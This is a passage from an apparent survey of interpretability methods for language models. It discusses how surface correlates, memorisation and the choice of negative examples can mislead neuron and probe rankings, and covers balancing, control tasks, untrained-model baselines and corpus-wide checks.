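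Balancing the data on one correlate leaves unmeasured correlates in place and can strengthen them. Suppose "could you" appears in 80% of the polite requests without "please", 10% of those with "please", and none of the rude ones. After balancing, half of the polite requests lack "please", so the share of polite requests containing "could you" rises from 17% to 45%. A neuron that responds to "could you" with strength 3 then rises from a score of 0.51 to 1.35 and overtakes the concept neuron, so a surface neuron is again at the top of the ranking.

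Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing cannot fully solve this problem. Their first example is a dataset of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once in each class, so no single word predicts the label, but each two-word phrase still does. A detector for "very good" would fire on half of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Balancing the phrases as well would mean including each one with both labels, which would leave nothing to learn. More generally, if the longest text has $n$ words, balancing every combination of up to $n$ words removes all information about the label.

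Schwartz and Stanovsky write about training data, and they accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations. Their argument applies to neuron searches because people express most concepts through words. A researcher who balanced "please", "thank you", "could you" and every other polite phrase would have few clear examples of politeness left. She has to decide which words are surface correlates and which belong to the concept, and she cannot determine this from the activations.

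Balancing a dataset also makes it less like ordinary text, because half of its polite requests now lack "please", up from a tenth. A neuron that detects indirect politeness will therefore rank higher than its role in everyday requests justifies. The balanced ranking is better evidence of what a neuron responds to, but the original frequencies give a better estimate of how often it would be right in practice.

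Finally, balancing the data changes a neuron's score without changing what the neuron responds to. For example, a neuron that responds to politeness with strength 1 and to "please" with strength 2 would score 2.6 in the original data and 1.0 in the balanced data, the same as the pure concept neuron. To tell the two neurons apart, the researcher has to compare requests with and without "please" within each class.

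### How strong a planted correlation has to be

Researchers have tested these effects by planting a correlation of known size in labelled data. Most of the experiments study whole directions, which are weighted sums over all the coordinates of a layer. The mean-difference direction is the most closely linked to neuron rankings, because its entries are the mean-difference scores of the individual coordinates. If that direction follows a surface correlate, some of those scores must too, though not necessarily the highest one.

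In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 English sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then varied the correlation between science and positive sentiment from 0 to 1. They trained probes to recognise the concepts from the middle layer of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on 1,007 sentences without the correlation. The probes' scores matched the true labels about equally well for training correlations up to 0.5, but the match was sharply worse at 0.9. The same happened when past tense was correlated with passive voice. Mueller and colleagues had balanced the positive and negative classes for each probe, but this doesn't remove the correlation between concepts.

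They conclude that, with a good method, researchers may not need to worry about correlates unless the correlation is nearly perfect. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives reason for more caution. Klein trained probes on the residual streams of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and introduced correlations by resampling. The strongest setting has $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, as in the politeness example, which gives a correlation of 0.8 when the classes are the same size.

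In one task, the concept was whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and the correlate was gender. Klein had a language model change only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name, then measured how far a probe's score moved as a share of the gap between its scores for surgeons and nurses. Among 65 Qwen probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing the gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of that gap. At $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.3$, the range for the most accurate probes was 1% to 14%.

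The two results are compatible because the tests differ in sensitivity. Suppose a score rises by 1 with the concept and by 0.2 with the correlate. On test data where the concept and the correlate are unrelated and equally common, the score's correlation with the concept label is $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, or 0.98. The correlate's effect on the score would barely change Mueller and colleagues' measure, but it is easy to detect with Klein's edits.

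Klein's experiments also separate the correlation in the dataset from the one in ordinary language. In Amazon reviews, words like "not" and "never" are more common in negative reviews than in positive ones (64% against 30%), while first-person words like "I" and "my" are about equally common in both. Klein planted the same correlation with negative sentiment in the training data, first for one type of word and then for the other. Compared with balanced training, the planted correlation raised the typical shift in the sentiment score by 9 to 11 percentage points for negation and 11 to 16 for first-person words. Researchers therefore cannot dismiss a correlate just because it has no natural connection to the concept.

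### Why accuracy gives little warning

In Klein's surgeon and nurse task, nearly all the probes had an AUROC of about 0.998. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Klein uses a small calculation to show that AUROC can be perfect even when a score depends on the correlate. In it, one score equals the concept, 0 or 1, and another equals the concept plus 0.4 times the correlate. Under the second score, negative examples never exceed 0.4 and positive ones never fall below 1, so its AUROC is perfect, just like the first score's.

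Across Klein's main tasks, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and its sensitivity to the correlate ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. Choosing the most accurate probe therefore did not reliably yield one that ignored the correlate.

Accuracy on the exceptions, the texts where concept and correlate disagreed, was more useful. For the surgeon and nurse task with Qwen, choosing the probe that did best on these texts reduced the average gender shift from 22% to 13% of the gap, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. When the choice included probes from which Klein had first removed the gender direction, the shift fell to 3%. In a separate test on toxic comments, the exceptions revealed that the probes with the highest ordinary accuracy usually ranked harmless comments that mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

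The exceptions can also expose surface neurons. In the politeness example, the concept neuron's gap is +1 on both the typical requests and the exceptions, while the surface neuron's gap changes from +2 to −2. The researcher has to look at the sign, because ranking neurons on the exceptions by absolute score, as is usual, would put the surface neuron first again. Klein similarly notes that a probe that simply reversed the correlate would classify the exceptions perfectly.

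Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, went further and trained probes without any examples of the concept. They worked with directions in ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For each object, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe, whose positive examples were all images that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing the object. The second probe detected the real object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe.

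The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute the overlap between the two probes mainly to spurious cues, such as roads for cars and grass for horses. Some of it could come from objects that resemble the target, since an image wrongly classified as a horse might show a cow.

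A second test supports their explanation. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary probes and from 80% to 54% for mean-difference directions, where guessing would give 50%. For probes trained to locate the object within the image, accuracy fell only from 63% to 59%. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop, but there is no obvious reason this would affect one type of probe more than another.

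### Selection rules and complete correlation

The calculation with two neurons implies that a joint probe should choose better coordinates than the mean-difference rule when the data contain some exceptions. Mueller and colleagues compared the two rules in Pythia-70M under planted correlations, selecting either the $k$ units with the largest mean differences or the $k$ units with the largest weights in an L1 probe. Only this experiment, among those discussed here, selects individual coordinates, and they come from the layer's output or an SAE rather than an MLP layer.

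L1 selection recovered the concepts better when $k$ was small, and the mean-difference rule generally overtook it between $k = 5$ and $k = 10$. L1's advantage at small $k$ fits the calculation, since the joint probe can give less weight to a unit that merely follows a correlate. A simpler cause could be that the L1 penalty tends to keep duplicate units off a short list, while the mean-difference rule does not. A longer list is more likely to include the concept's own units under either rule, and the probe retrained on that list can reweight the units.

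More data may also help a joint probe more than it helps the mean-difference rule. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that ordinary probes became more accurate as the training set grew from 10 to 250 images per class, but mean-difference directions did not. Their explanation is that averaging gives rare exceptions little weight. If a spurious cue appears in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception lowers the average by only 1%, whereas a classifier can move its boundary to fit that example.

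When the correlation is complete, neither rule has exceptions to use, and the stronger response wins. Let the concept shift a text's activations by a vector $u$ and the correlate shift them by $v$. If the two always occur together, the mean-difference direction is $u + v$. Now compare a text that has only the concept with one that has only the correlate. The difference between their scores is

$$(u + v)\cdot u - (u + v)\cdot v = \lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2$$

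The direction therefore follows whichever property changes the activations more. In the politeness example, politeness contributes 1 to the score and "please" contributes 4, so a rude request with "please" would score as more polite than a polite one without it.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) trained probes on data in which two properties were perfectly correlated, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses, then tested them on balanced data, once for profession and once for gender. A probe that followed only one property would score 100% on that test and 50% on the other. In Pythia-70M, the probes mostly followed gender. In Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained in large batches scored below 55% on gender, and a high learning rate made probes vary in which property they followed and how strongly. Probes trained on the same labels can therefore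 learn different properties, depending on the model and on training settings unrelated to the concept.

### What remains after balancing

Klein's balanced training sets removed most of the effect. For the biographies and both Amazon tasks, changing the correlate shifted the scores of the most accurate probes by an average of no more than 8% of the gap between classes. The exception was a set of restaurant reviews, where the concept was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the correlate was their opinion of the food. There, the average shift in Qwen was still between 2% and 28%.

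Klein traces this remainder to the model's activations. The directions for service and food opinions overlap, with cosines between 0.65 and 0.83, so any probe that follows one will partly follow the other. In a simulation with two artificial directions, increasing the overlap under balanced training raised the sensitivity to the correlate by more than 80% of the class gap, while the AUROC of ordinary probes changed by at most 0.03. Overlapping directions are analogous to the neuron that responds to both politeness and "please".

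Even when concepts are only weakly correlated in the data, changing the feature for one concept can also affect others in the model's output. Mueller and colleagues took the SAE feature that best matched each concept, set it to a high value and measured the change in every concept at the final layer. In Pythia-70M, with a planted correlation of only 0.1 and a standard SAE, the other concepts together changed about three times as much as the intended one. Raising the correlation to 0.9 barely changed this ratio, so the side effects did not come mainly from the confounded data.

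## Random labels and untrained models as baselines

Balanced sampling controls only for correlates that a researcher has thought of and can measure. In datasets of labelled words, the word itself is almost always correlated with the label. "January" is always a month and "the" is nearly always an article, so a probe can score well by learning which label goes with which word. The activations then only have to identify the word, and a neuron that helps identify it can look like a neuron for months or articles.

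### The control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise words by training it on random labels. Suppose the real task is to tell nouns from verbs. The researcher tosses a coin to label each word type (distinct word form) as a noun or a verb. "Dog" and "sleep" might come up as nouns, and "tree" and "bark" as verbs. She then relabels every occurrence to match, so "bark" counts as a verb both in "dogs bark" and in "the bark of the tree", and trains a new probe of the same kind on the same activations with the new labels. Because the labels in this control task don't depend on grammar, the probe has to identify each word and learn which label goes with it.

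Suppose 900 of the 1,000 words in the test data also occur in the training data. A probe that memorises every random label in training gets those 900 right and half of the other 100 right by chance, for a control accuracy of 95%. No probe can be expected to do better. A weaker probe might memorise the labels of only 540 words and get half of the other 460 right by chance, for a control accuracy of 77%. If both probes score 94% on the real task, their selectivities (real accuracy minus control accuracy) are −1 and 17 points. The weaker probe's 94% is better evidence that the activations carry information about nouns and verbs, because memorising explains less of it.

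Hewitt and Liang used the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text. They drew random tags in proportion to how often the real tags occurred. They took activations from the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM-based language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted weights | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
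| One hidden layer of 1,000 coordinates | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 coordinates | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with the large hidden layer was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it also learned nearly all the random tags. Shrinking the layer to 10 coordinates barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

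The probes also made different mistakes. The one with the large hidden layer often mistagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined the final "s" with separate evidence that the word was part of a name.

Researchers still use the method, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and have adapted it to control for properties other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gives each position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels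 among activations at the same position, which preserves that position's success rate but breaks any other link between activation and label. At the layers of main interest, all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average gain in AUROC was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Selectivity of top-ranked units

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied selectivity to a ranking of units. They joined the layers of BERT into one list of 9,984 units, trained a linear probe with the elastic-net penalty to predict part-of-speech tags, and ranked the units by weight. They then retrained the probe on the top units only, adding 1% of the network at a time until accuracy came close to the full probe's. They did the same for XLNet, ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo.

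| Model | Units, all → top | Accuracy, all → top | Selectivity, all → top |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9,984 → 400 | 96.04% → 95.86% | 14.45 → 31.68 |
| XLNet | 9,984 → 400 | 96.13% → 96.49% | 23.49 → 31.82 |
| Transformer ELMo | 7,168 → 430 | 96.39% → 96.07% | 22.65 → 37.31 |
| ELMo | 3,072 → 368 | 96.48% → 96.22% | 19.82 → 38.51 |

BERT's accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of its gain in selectivity came from the control task, where accuracy fell from about 82% to 64%. Durrani and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the smaller probe memorises less and that their selection works. The first conclusion follows from the results, but the second is less secure, because a probe with fewer inputs can memorise less whichever inputs it has. The probe has one weight for each combination of unit and tag, so going from 9,984 units to 400 removes 96% of the weights. Hewitt and Liang gained 7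 points of selectivity by restricting a linear probe, without selecting any units. Comparing the top 400 units with 400 random ones would separate the two effects.

XLNet has as many units as BERT, but its full probe is 9 points more selective, so selectivity doesn't depend only on the number of inputs. Word identity may be harder to read from XLNet's activations.

Durrani and colleagues also tested the ranking more directly, by keeping 20% of BERT's units, setting the rest to zero and running the trained probe again. Part-of-speech accuracy was 90% with the top units, 28% with random ones and 17% with the bottom ones. Part of this gap is to be expected, since a probe depends most on the units to which it gives the largest weights. The gap was much smaller on a harder task, labeling each word's role in the structure of the sentence, where the top units reached 75% and random ones 71%.

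Durrani and colleagues used selectivity only to check the probes and chose units by accuracy. They considered choosing units by selectivity but found no obvious way to optimise it, because removing a unit may lower accuracy without changing selectivity.

### When a reversed ranking wins

Antverg and Belinkov ranked units by mean difference, by the weights of a linear probe and by the greedy Gaussian search. They used each ranking in its proper order and in reverse, added a random order, and gave the top units from all seven lists to both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They repeated this in 156 settings drawn from nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers of multilingual BERT. They found that a reversed ranking can outperform a properly ordered one if its probe is strong enough.

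In almost half of the settings, all the proper rankings beat the random order, which beat all the reversed rankings, as one would hope. In a second group, which included most of the part-of-speech settings, the Gaussian probe won even with units in random or reversed order. Memorisation helps with parts of speech because many of them consist of a few function words, and the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one above a certain number of units.

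In other settings, the linear probe outperformed the Gaussian probe with a random or reversed ranking. This happened because the activations did not fit the bell curves that the Gaussian probe assumes, not because of memorisation. The Gaussian probe's accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common label.

When the probe was held fixed, the proper rankings usually beat the random order, which usually beat the reversed rankings. Researchers can therefore compare rankings by accuracy if they use the same probe for all. They should still try more than one probe, since the linear probe did better on small sets with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

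Antverg and Belinkov also report that, of the 100 units the mean-difference ranking put first for grammatical number in Spanish, 70 were also among the top 100 in French, where chance would give 13. This much overlap is hard to explain by units that memorised individual Spanish words. However, units that respond to a final "s" could produce it, because both languages usually mark the plural with that ending.

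### Months, interjections and short word lists

Several studies report that small, fixed classes of words need few units. For each label, Dalvi and colleagues counted the units in a translation model that together carried a quarter of a probe's weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen each, while the months of the year needed "just a couple". Durrani and colleagues found that interjections and the word "to" needed fewer units than plural names in all four of their models.

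These findings could reflect how the model organises grammar and meaning, or just the length of the word lists. There are only twelve months, and their names rarely mean anything else. A model with a few units that respond to those names would give the same result even if it had no general representation of months. The two explanations cannot be separated at all for "to", because the Penn Treebank gives that word its own tag.

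Neither study tested whether a word list is enough, so that claim is an inference. One test would be to pick twelve unrelated words about as common as the months, label them as a class, and count the units a probe needs for them. If random lists also needed only a couple of units, the small number for months would be little evidence of anything particular to months. If random lists needed many more, the months would have to share something in the activations beyond being twelve frequent words. The experiment should use many lists, because the words in any one list might happen to share a unit.

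Dalvi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Of the ten words that most strongly activate their month unit, nine are months and the tenth is "presidential". The unit is therefore not a pure month detector, but we can't tell from the list whether it responds to a shared meaning or to particular words. They also compared their probes with a lookup rule that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data, and gives unknown words the most common tag overall. For English parts of speech, the rule scored 91.6% and the probe on the translation model scored 93.5%, which fell to 89.1% when they retrained it on only the top 10% of units. For French word forms, the rule scored 89.5% and even the full probe scored only 88.0%. A word list can therefore achieve much of the probes' accuracy on the whole task, but this doesn't show that any particular unit implements one.

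Durrani and colleagues explain their own result similarly, suggesting that function words and unambiguous words need fewer units because they don't require context.

### What selectivity leaves open

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the activations encode the property. This claim is too strong if the same words always carry the same label, especially if the probe uses only one neuron.

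Suppose a dataset has 20 nouns and 20 verbs, each occurring 25 times and always in the same role. One neuron responds to 18 word forms, all of them verbs in this dataset. It would also fire on "run" in "a morning run", but the dataset contains no such phrase. A probe that uses only this neuron classifies all 500 noun occurrences and 450 of the 500 verb occurrences correctly, for an accuracy of 95%.

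In the control task, the neuron still divides the words into a group of 18 and a group of 22, but the labels within each group are now random. The probe does best by giving each group its more common label, which gets 59% right on average, so the neuron's selectivity is 36 points. A neuron that responded to the grammatical role of verbs and misclassified the same two words would have the same selectivity. The control score is low only because one neuron cannot store 40 arbitrary labels. Selectivity is useful for judging a probe with thousands of inputs, but nearly every probe with a single input will pass this test.

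A better control for this purpose would shuffle the real labels among the occurrences of each word, as the chain-of-thought study shuffles them within each position. For a word like "bark", this would break the link between label and context while preserving how often the word is a noun. But in the 40-word dataset, the shuffle would change nothing, because every word has only one label. Every neuron would have a selectivity of zero, since the dataset has no evidence to separate grammatical role from word identity.

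*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related objection to the original control task. The task gives each word the same label in every context, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best possible model just memorises each word's label. Real language also contains words whose label depends on context.

The control score may not depend only on the probe, either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the usual classifier with a learned prompt that makes the language model output the label. This method reached 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. If the activations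 identify the word, they contain enough information to determine any label that depends only on the word, including a random one.

### Random labels for the ranking itself

In a neuron search, repeating the whole ranking with random labels is more informative than retraining only the final probe on them. The best score from the repeated search shows how high a neuron can score by chance. The result depends on whether the researcher randomises the labels by occurrence or by word type.

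Take the 40 words again, with 1,000 occurrences in total, and a model with 524,288 neurons, like the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Suppose each neuron's activation depends only on the word, with a standard deviation of 1 across words, and that the neurons are independent and their activations follow a bell curve. If the researcher assigns labels at random to the 1,000 occurrences, the standard deviation of a neuron's mean-difference score is

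$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{500} + \tfrac{1}{500}} \approx 0.06$$

and the largest of the 524,288 scores will typically be about 0.3. If she assigns them to the 40 word types instead, with 20 in each class, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 0.32$$

and the largest score will be about 1.5. A neuron that scores 1.0 on the real labels would therefore look remarkable against the first baseline and unremarkable against the second. Real neurons are correlated, which lowers the best chance score, and many have rare, very high activations, which raise it. But the main point does not depend on these details: more occurrences of the same 40 words do not provide more than 40 independent examples.

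### Keeping the test words out of training

Testing the probe on new words detects memorisation more directly. The researcher splits the word types into two groups, uses the occurrences of one group to select neurons and train the probe, and measures accuracy on the other. Suppose a neuron fires only on "is", "has" and "said", which together account for 40% of the verb occurrences in a dataset with equal numbers of nouns and verbs. If the researcher splits the sentences at random, the neuron classifies 70% of the test words correctly. If she splits the word types instead, and all three words are in the training group, the neuron never fires on the test words and its accuracy falls to 50%.

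Dividing by word type can still put "body" in one group and "bodies" in the other. If the concept is a matter of meaning, such as being a part of the body, the researcher should divide by lemma, the dictionary form that related word forms share. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) does this for pairs of related words. If the training data include the pair "body" and "leg", no test pair contains "body", "bodies", "leg" or "legs". Dividing single words by lemma loses no data, but dividing pairs means discarding every pair with one word in each group. If 80% of the lemmas are in the training group and words pair up at random, 64% of the pairs remain for training, only 4% remain for testing, and 32% are discarded.

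Neuron studies have often relied on a weaker precaution. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used the existing splits of their annotated texts, in which the same word can occur in both the training and test data, but excluded any grammatical value with fewer than 100 word types in any split. Antverg and Belinkov applied the same filter and found that it made memorisation harder, mainly by removing function words. A probe can still memorise common words that occur in both the training and test data.

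Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also ran their search on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. With the best 50 units, fastText predicted most grammatical attributes better than BERT did, the exceptions being animacy, gender and number. It also needed only about 10 units, while BERT needed 35. Their Gaussian method may suit fastText's vectors better than BERT's, but the result shows that the form of a word is often enough to predict its grammar. Where word form is enough, a BERT unit's success at predicting an attribute is weak evidence that the unit uses context.

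Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, measured how much repeated words affect probing results. They examined 17 datasets and found that a probe could label 97% of the part-of-speech test items in the Penn Treebank by memorising the training data. When they removed these items, the accuracy of a linear probe on BERT fell from about 97% to 83%. They trained the probe on all the words and removed items only from the test, so this is not quite a division by word type. The roughly 1,600 remaining items are also probably unusual, since common words are the most likely to appear in training. But 83% is high for 45 tags, so memorised words cannot explain most of what the probe reads from BERT.

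Some neurons that respond to surface features pass even when the verbs are strictly divided into two groups. A detector for the ending "-ed" would still look like a past-tense neuron, because regular verbs in both groups have that ending. The researcher could check for this by selecting neurons on regular verbs and testing them on irregular ones, such as "held" and "slept". A neuron that responds to a long list of verbs would also pass if the list included words from both groups. A neuron that responds to word position would pass too, because verbs in both groups follow their subjects equally often.

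### Untrained models

Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the model with a network that has the same architecture and random weights. The researcher runs the same texts through this network and trains the same kind of probe on its activations. The untrained network has not learned any grammar, but its activations still differ from word to word because each token enters the network as a different vector. A probe can use these differences to memorise labels, so any accuracy it reaches on the untrained network does not require a learned representation of the concept.

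Ray Choudhury and Kalra compared BERT with an untrained copy. The table shows the accuracy of their probes on Penn Treebank tags before and after they removed the test items that a probe could classify by memorization. The figures for all items are calculated from the drops they report.

| Model and probe | All test items | Without memorisable items |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, linear | 97% | 83% |
| Untrained BERT, linear | 66% | 25% |
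| BERT, hidden layer | 97% | 84% |
| Untrained BERT, hidden layer | 83% | 49% |

On the full test, the probe with a hidden layer scored only 14 points lower on the untrained network than on the trained one. The gap grew to 35 points on the harder items, as expected if the probe's accuracy had depended on memorised words. The same pattern appeared in 11 of the 17 datasets. In some of the others, the linear probe scored almost the same on both networks even after the removal. For predicting whether two words in a Penn Treebank sentence are grammatically linked, it scored 64% on BERT and 63% on the untrained copy. The probe with a hidden layer scored 87% and 80%, so the result of an untrained baseline also depends on the probe.

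The baseline also depends on how much of the model is random. Hewitt and Liang used a network with random LSTM layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tags with this network and 96.6% with ELMo's second trained layer, but selectivity was 20.6 points for the partly random network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Word identity was apparently harder to read from the trained layer, so Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe must have relied more on other information there. By accuracy alone, the trained layer would seem to have added almost nothing. Comparison with a partly random network controls for what the word vectors already contain, while comparison with a fully random network controls only for what a probe can do with arbitrary vectors for each token.

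For neurons, the natural baseline is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and compare the top scores. In a random network, a neuron's response to a word has no systematic connection to the word's label, so the best neuron will score well mostly by luck, much as it does when labels are assigned randomly to word types. Position and length can still raise some scores, because an untrained transformer also receives information about position.

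Comparison with the untrained copy does not rule out surface neurons that develop during training. For example, random weights are unlikely to produce the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found, because most of these respond to several forms of one word. A neuron that seems to represent the concept of months could therefore score far above any neuron in the untrained copy and still detect only the names of the twelve months.

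## Checking top-ranked neurons on wider text

Random labels and untrained models help show whether a neuron's score could come from chance or memorisation, but they don't show how the neuron responds to text outside the probing dataset. A neuron that separates politicians' names from random words may also fire on footballers' names, and no score from a dataset without footballers will reveal this. Researchers can add other things the neuron might plausibly respond to, such as footballers' names, to the negative examples. They can also record the neuron's activations on a large amount of ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues, who probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, give the most detailed account of both checks.

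### What the negative examples rule out

Gurnee and colleagues use the search for a politician neuron to explain why the choice of negative examples matters. If all the examples are names of people, some of them politicians, the search cannot distinguish a politician neuron from one that fires on anything political, such as "The Democratic Party". Random tokens are also inadequate as negatives because very few of them belong to people's names, so a neuron that fires on any person could be mistaken for a politician neuron.

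Suppose a model has three neurons whose activation is 1 when they fire and 0 otherwise. One fires only on politicians' names, one on all people's names, and one on all political language, including politicians' names. Among random tokens that are not politicians' names, 1% belong to other people's names and 3% to political language. The table shows the mean-difference scores with three sets of negatives.

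| Negative examples | Politician neuron | Person neuron | Politics neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of athletes and singers | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Random tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Half names of athletes and singers, half words like "parliament" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the mixed negatives clearly separate the politician neuron from both alternatives. With random tokens as negatives, a politician neuron that missed 2% of the names would score 0.98 and rank below the person neuron.

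In their own datasets, Gurnee and colleagues chose negatives to suit each property. For verb tense, they used only other verbs. For mathematical notation with a natural counterpart, such as numerators and denominators, they took half the negatives from the counterpart and half at random. Each choice leaves some kinds of text untested. For example, if all the negatives were verbs, a neuron that fires on both past-tense verbs and dates would seem to respond only to past-tense verbs.

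Like balanced sampling, this approach depends on the researcher thinking of the alternatives. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a way to find some of them automatically. For each SAE feature, the method finds the other features that fire on the most similar set of texts, then tests whether the feature's description fits its own texts better than theirs. In one existing set of annotations, 101 features shared the description "plural nouns", which therefore could not distinguish them from one another. A researcher studying neurons could likewise take negative examples from texts that activate the neurons most similar to the chosen one.

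### From the probing dataset to ordinary text

To describe how well a neuron matches a concept, Gurnee and colleagues count true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the neuron's activations that occur on instances of the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the neuron activates. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron represents something broader than the concept, or several unrelated things, while high precision with low recall suggests something narrower.

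One neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model fired on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other past participles. Another fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither matches a standard grammatical category.

A neuron that follows a surface correlate can lose precision and recall on wider text. In the invented politeness dataset, a neuron that fires on "please" has 90% precision and 90% recall. Suppose a broader collection has equal numbers of polite and rude requests, and "please" appears in 40% of the polite ones and 30% of the rude ones. The neuron's precision then falls to 57% and its recall to 40%.

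Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each compound, they collected 2,000 short texts that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with the first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 that ended with a different first word followed by the same second word. The last two groups rule out neurons that respond to only one of the words. Many individual neurons still distinguished the full compound from the other texts almost perfectly.

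On 300 million tokens of ordinary text, these neurons fired on many unrelated phrases, so their precision was low even though their recall was high. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", presumably the beginning of "International Covenant". The probing dataset could not reveal these unrelated responses because nearly all its negative examples shared a word with the target phrase.

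A list of the strongest activations would have been misleading too. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples for the "prime factors" neuron were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The model seems to represent the phrases with several neurons at once. Adding the activations of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed, although each neuron also fired on many other things.

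**Athletes.** For each of five sports, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish its players from other athletes, using only the activations at the surnames. They also calculated each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the neurons fired on words related to the sport in general, including players' names. Such neurons have high recall but low precision as detectors of basketball players, for example.

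The hockey neuron was an exception because it appeared to respond to Canada. It probably ranked highly because many professional hockey players are Canadian, while few players in the other four sports are. A Canada neuron would have low precision for hockey players because it would also fire on "Toronto", and imperfect recall because it would miss players from Sweden. Canadian athletes from other sports would have been useful negative examples.

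**Paper titles.** One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles. The difference arises because titles are much more common in the probing dataset than in the papers themselves. If a neuron fires on a share $r$ of the concept's tokens and a share $f$ of all other tokens, and the concept makes up a share $\pi$ of the text, its precision is

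$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose $r$ is 95% and $f$ is 1%. If 26% of the examples are positive, as in Gurnee and colleagues' data on scientific papers, precision is 97% and the F1 score is 0.96. If titles make up 1% of the running text, precision falls to 49%, although the neuron's recall is the same. Better negatives would have exposed the problem earlier. If half of the negatives were section titles and the neuron fired on all of them, precision in the probing dataset would be 40% and the F1 score 0.56.

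The evidence for the French neuron was stronger. Gurnee and colleagues also recorded its activation at every token, which would have shown if it fired only on French nouns. Its recall was high, and its known false positives, such as French names, were closely related to French.

Gurnee and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. Suppose a neuron fires on 30 million French tokens in a large corpus and on an unrelated phrase that occurs 3,000 times. A researcher who inspects 1,000 random activations has only about a 10% chance of seeing the phrase. They therefore recommend looking at the neuron's strongest activations in kinds of text that are expected to contain little French.

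### Patterns that change with the corpus

Even a large corpus can mislead if all its text is of one kind. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used four collections of sentences: questions from Quora, passages from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia text and novels. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded the activations of the 768 units in its last layer at a special token that precedes each sentence. They then looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a unit most strongly.

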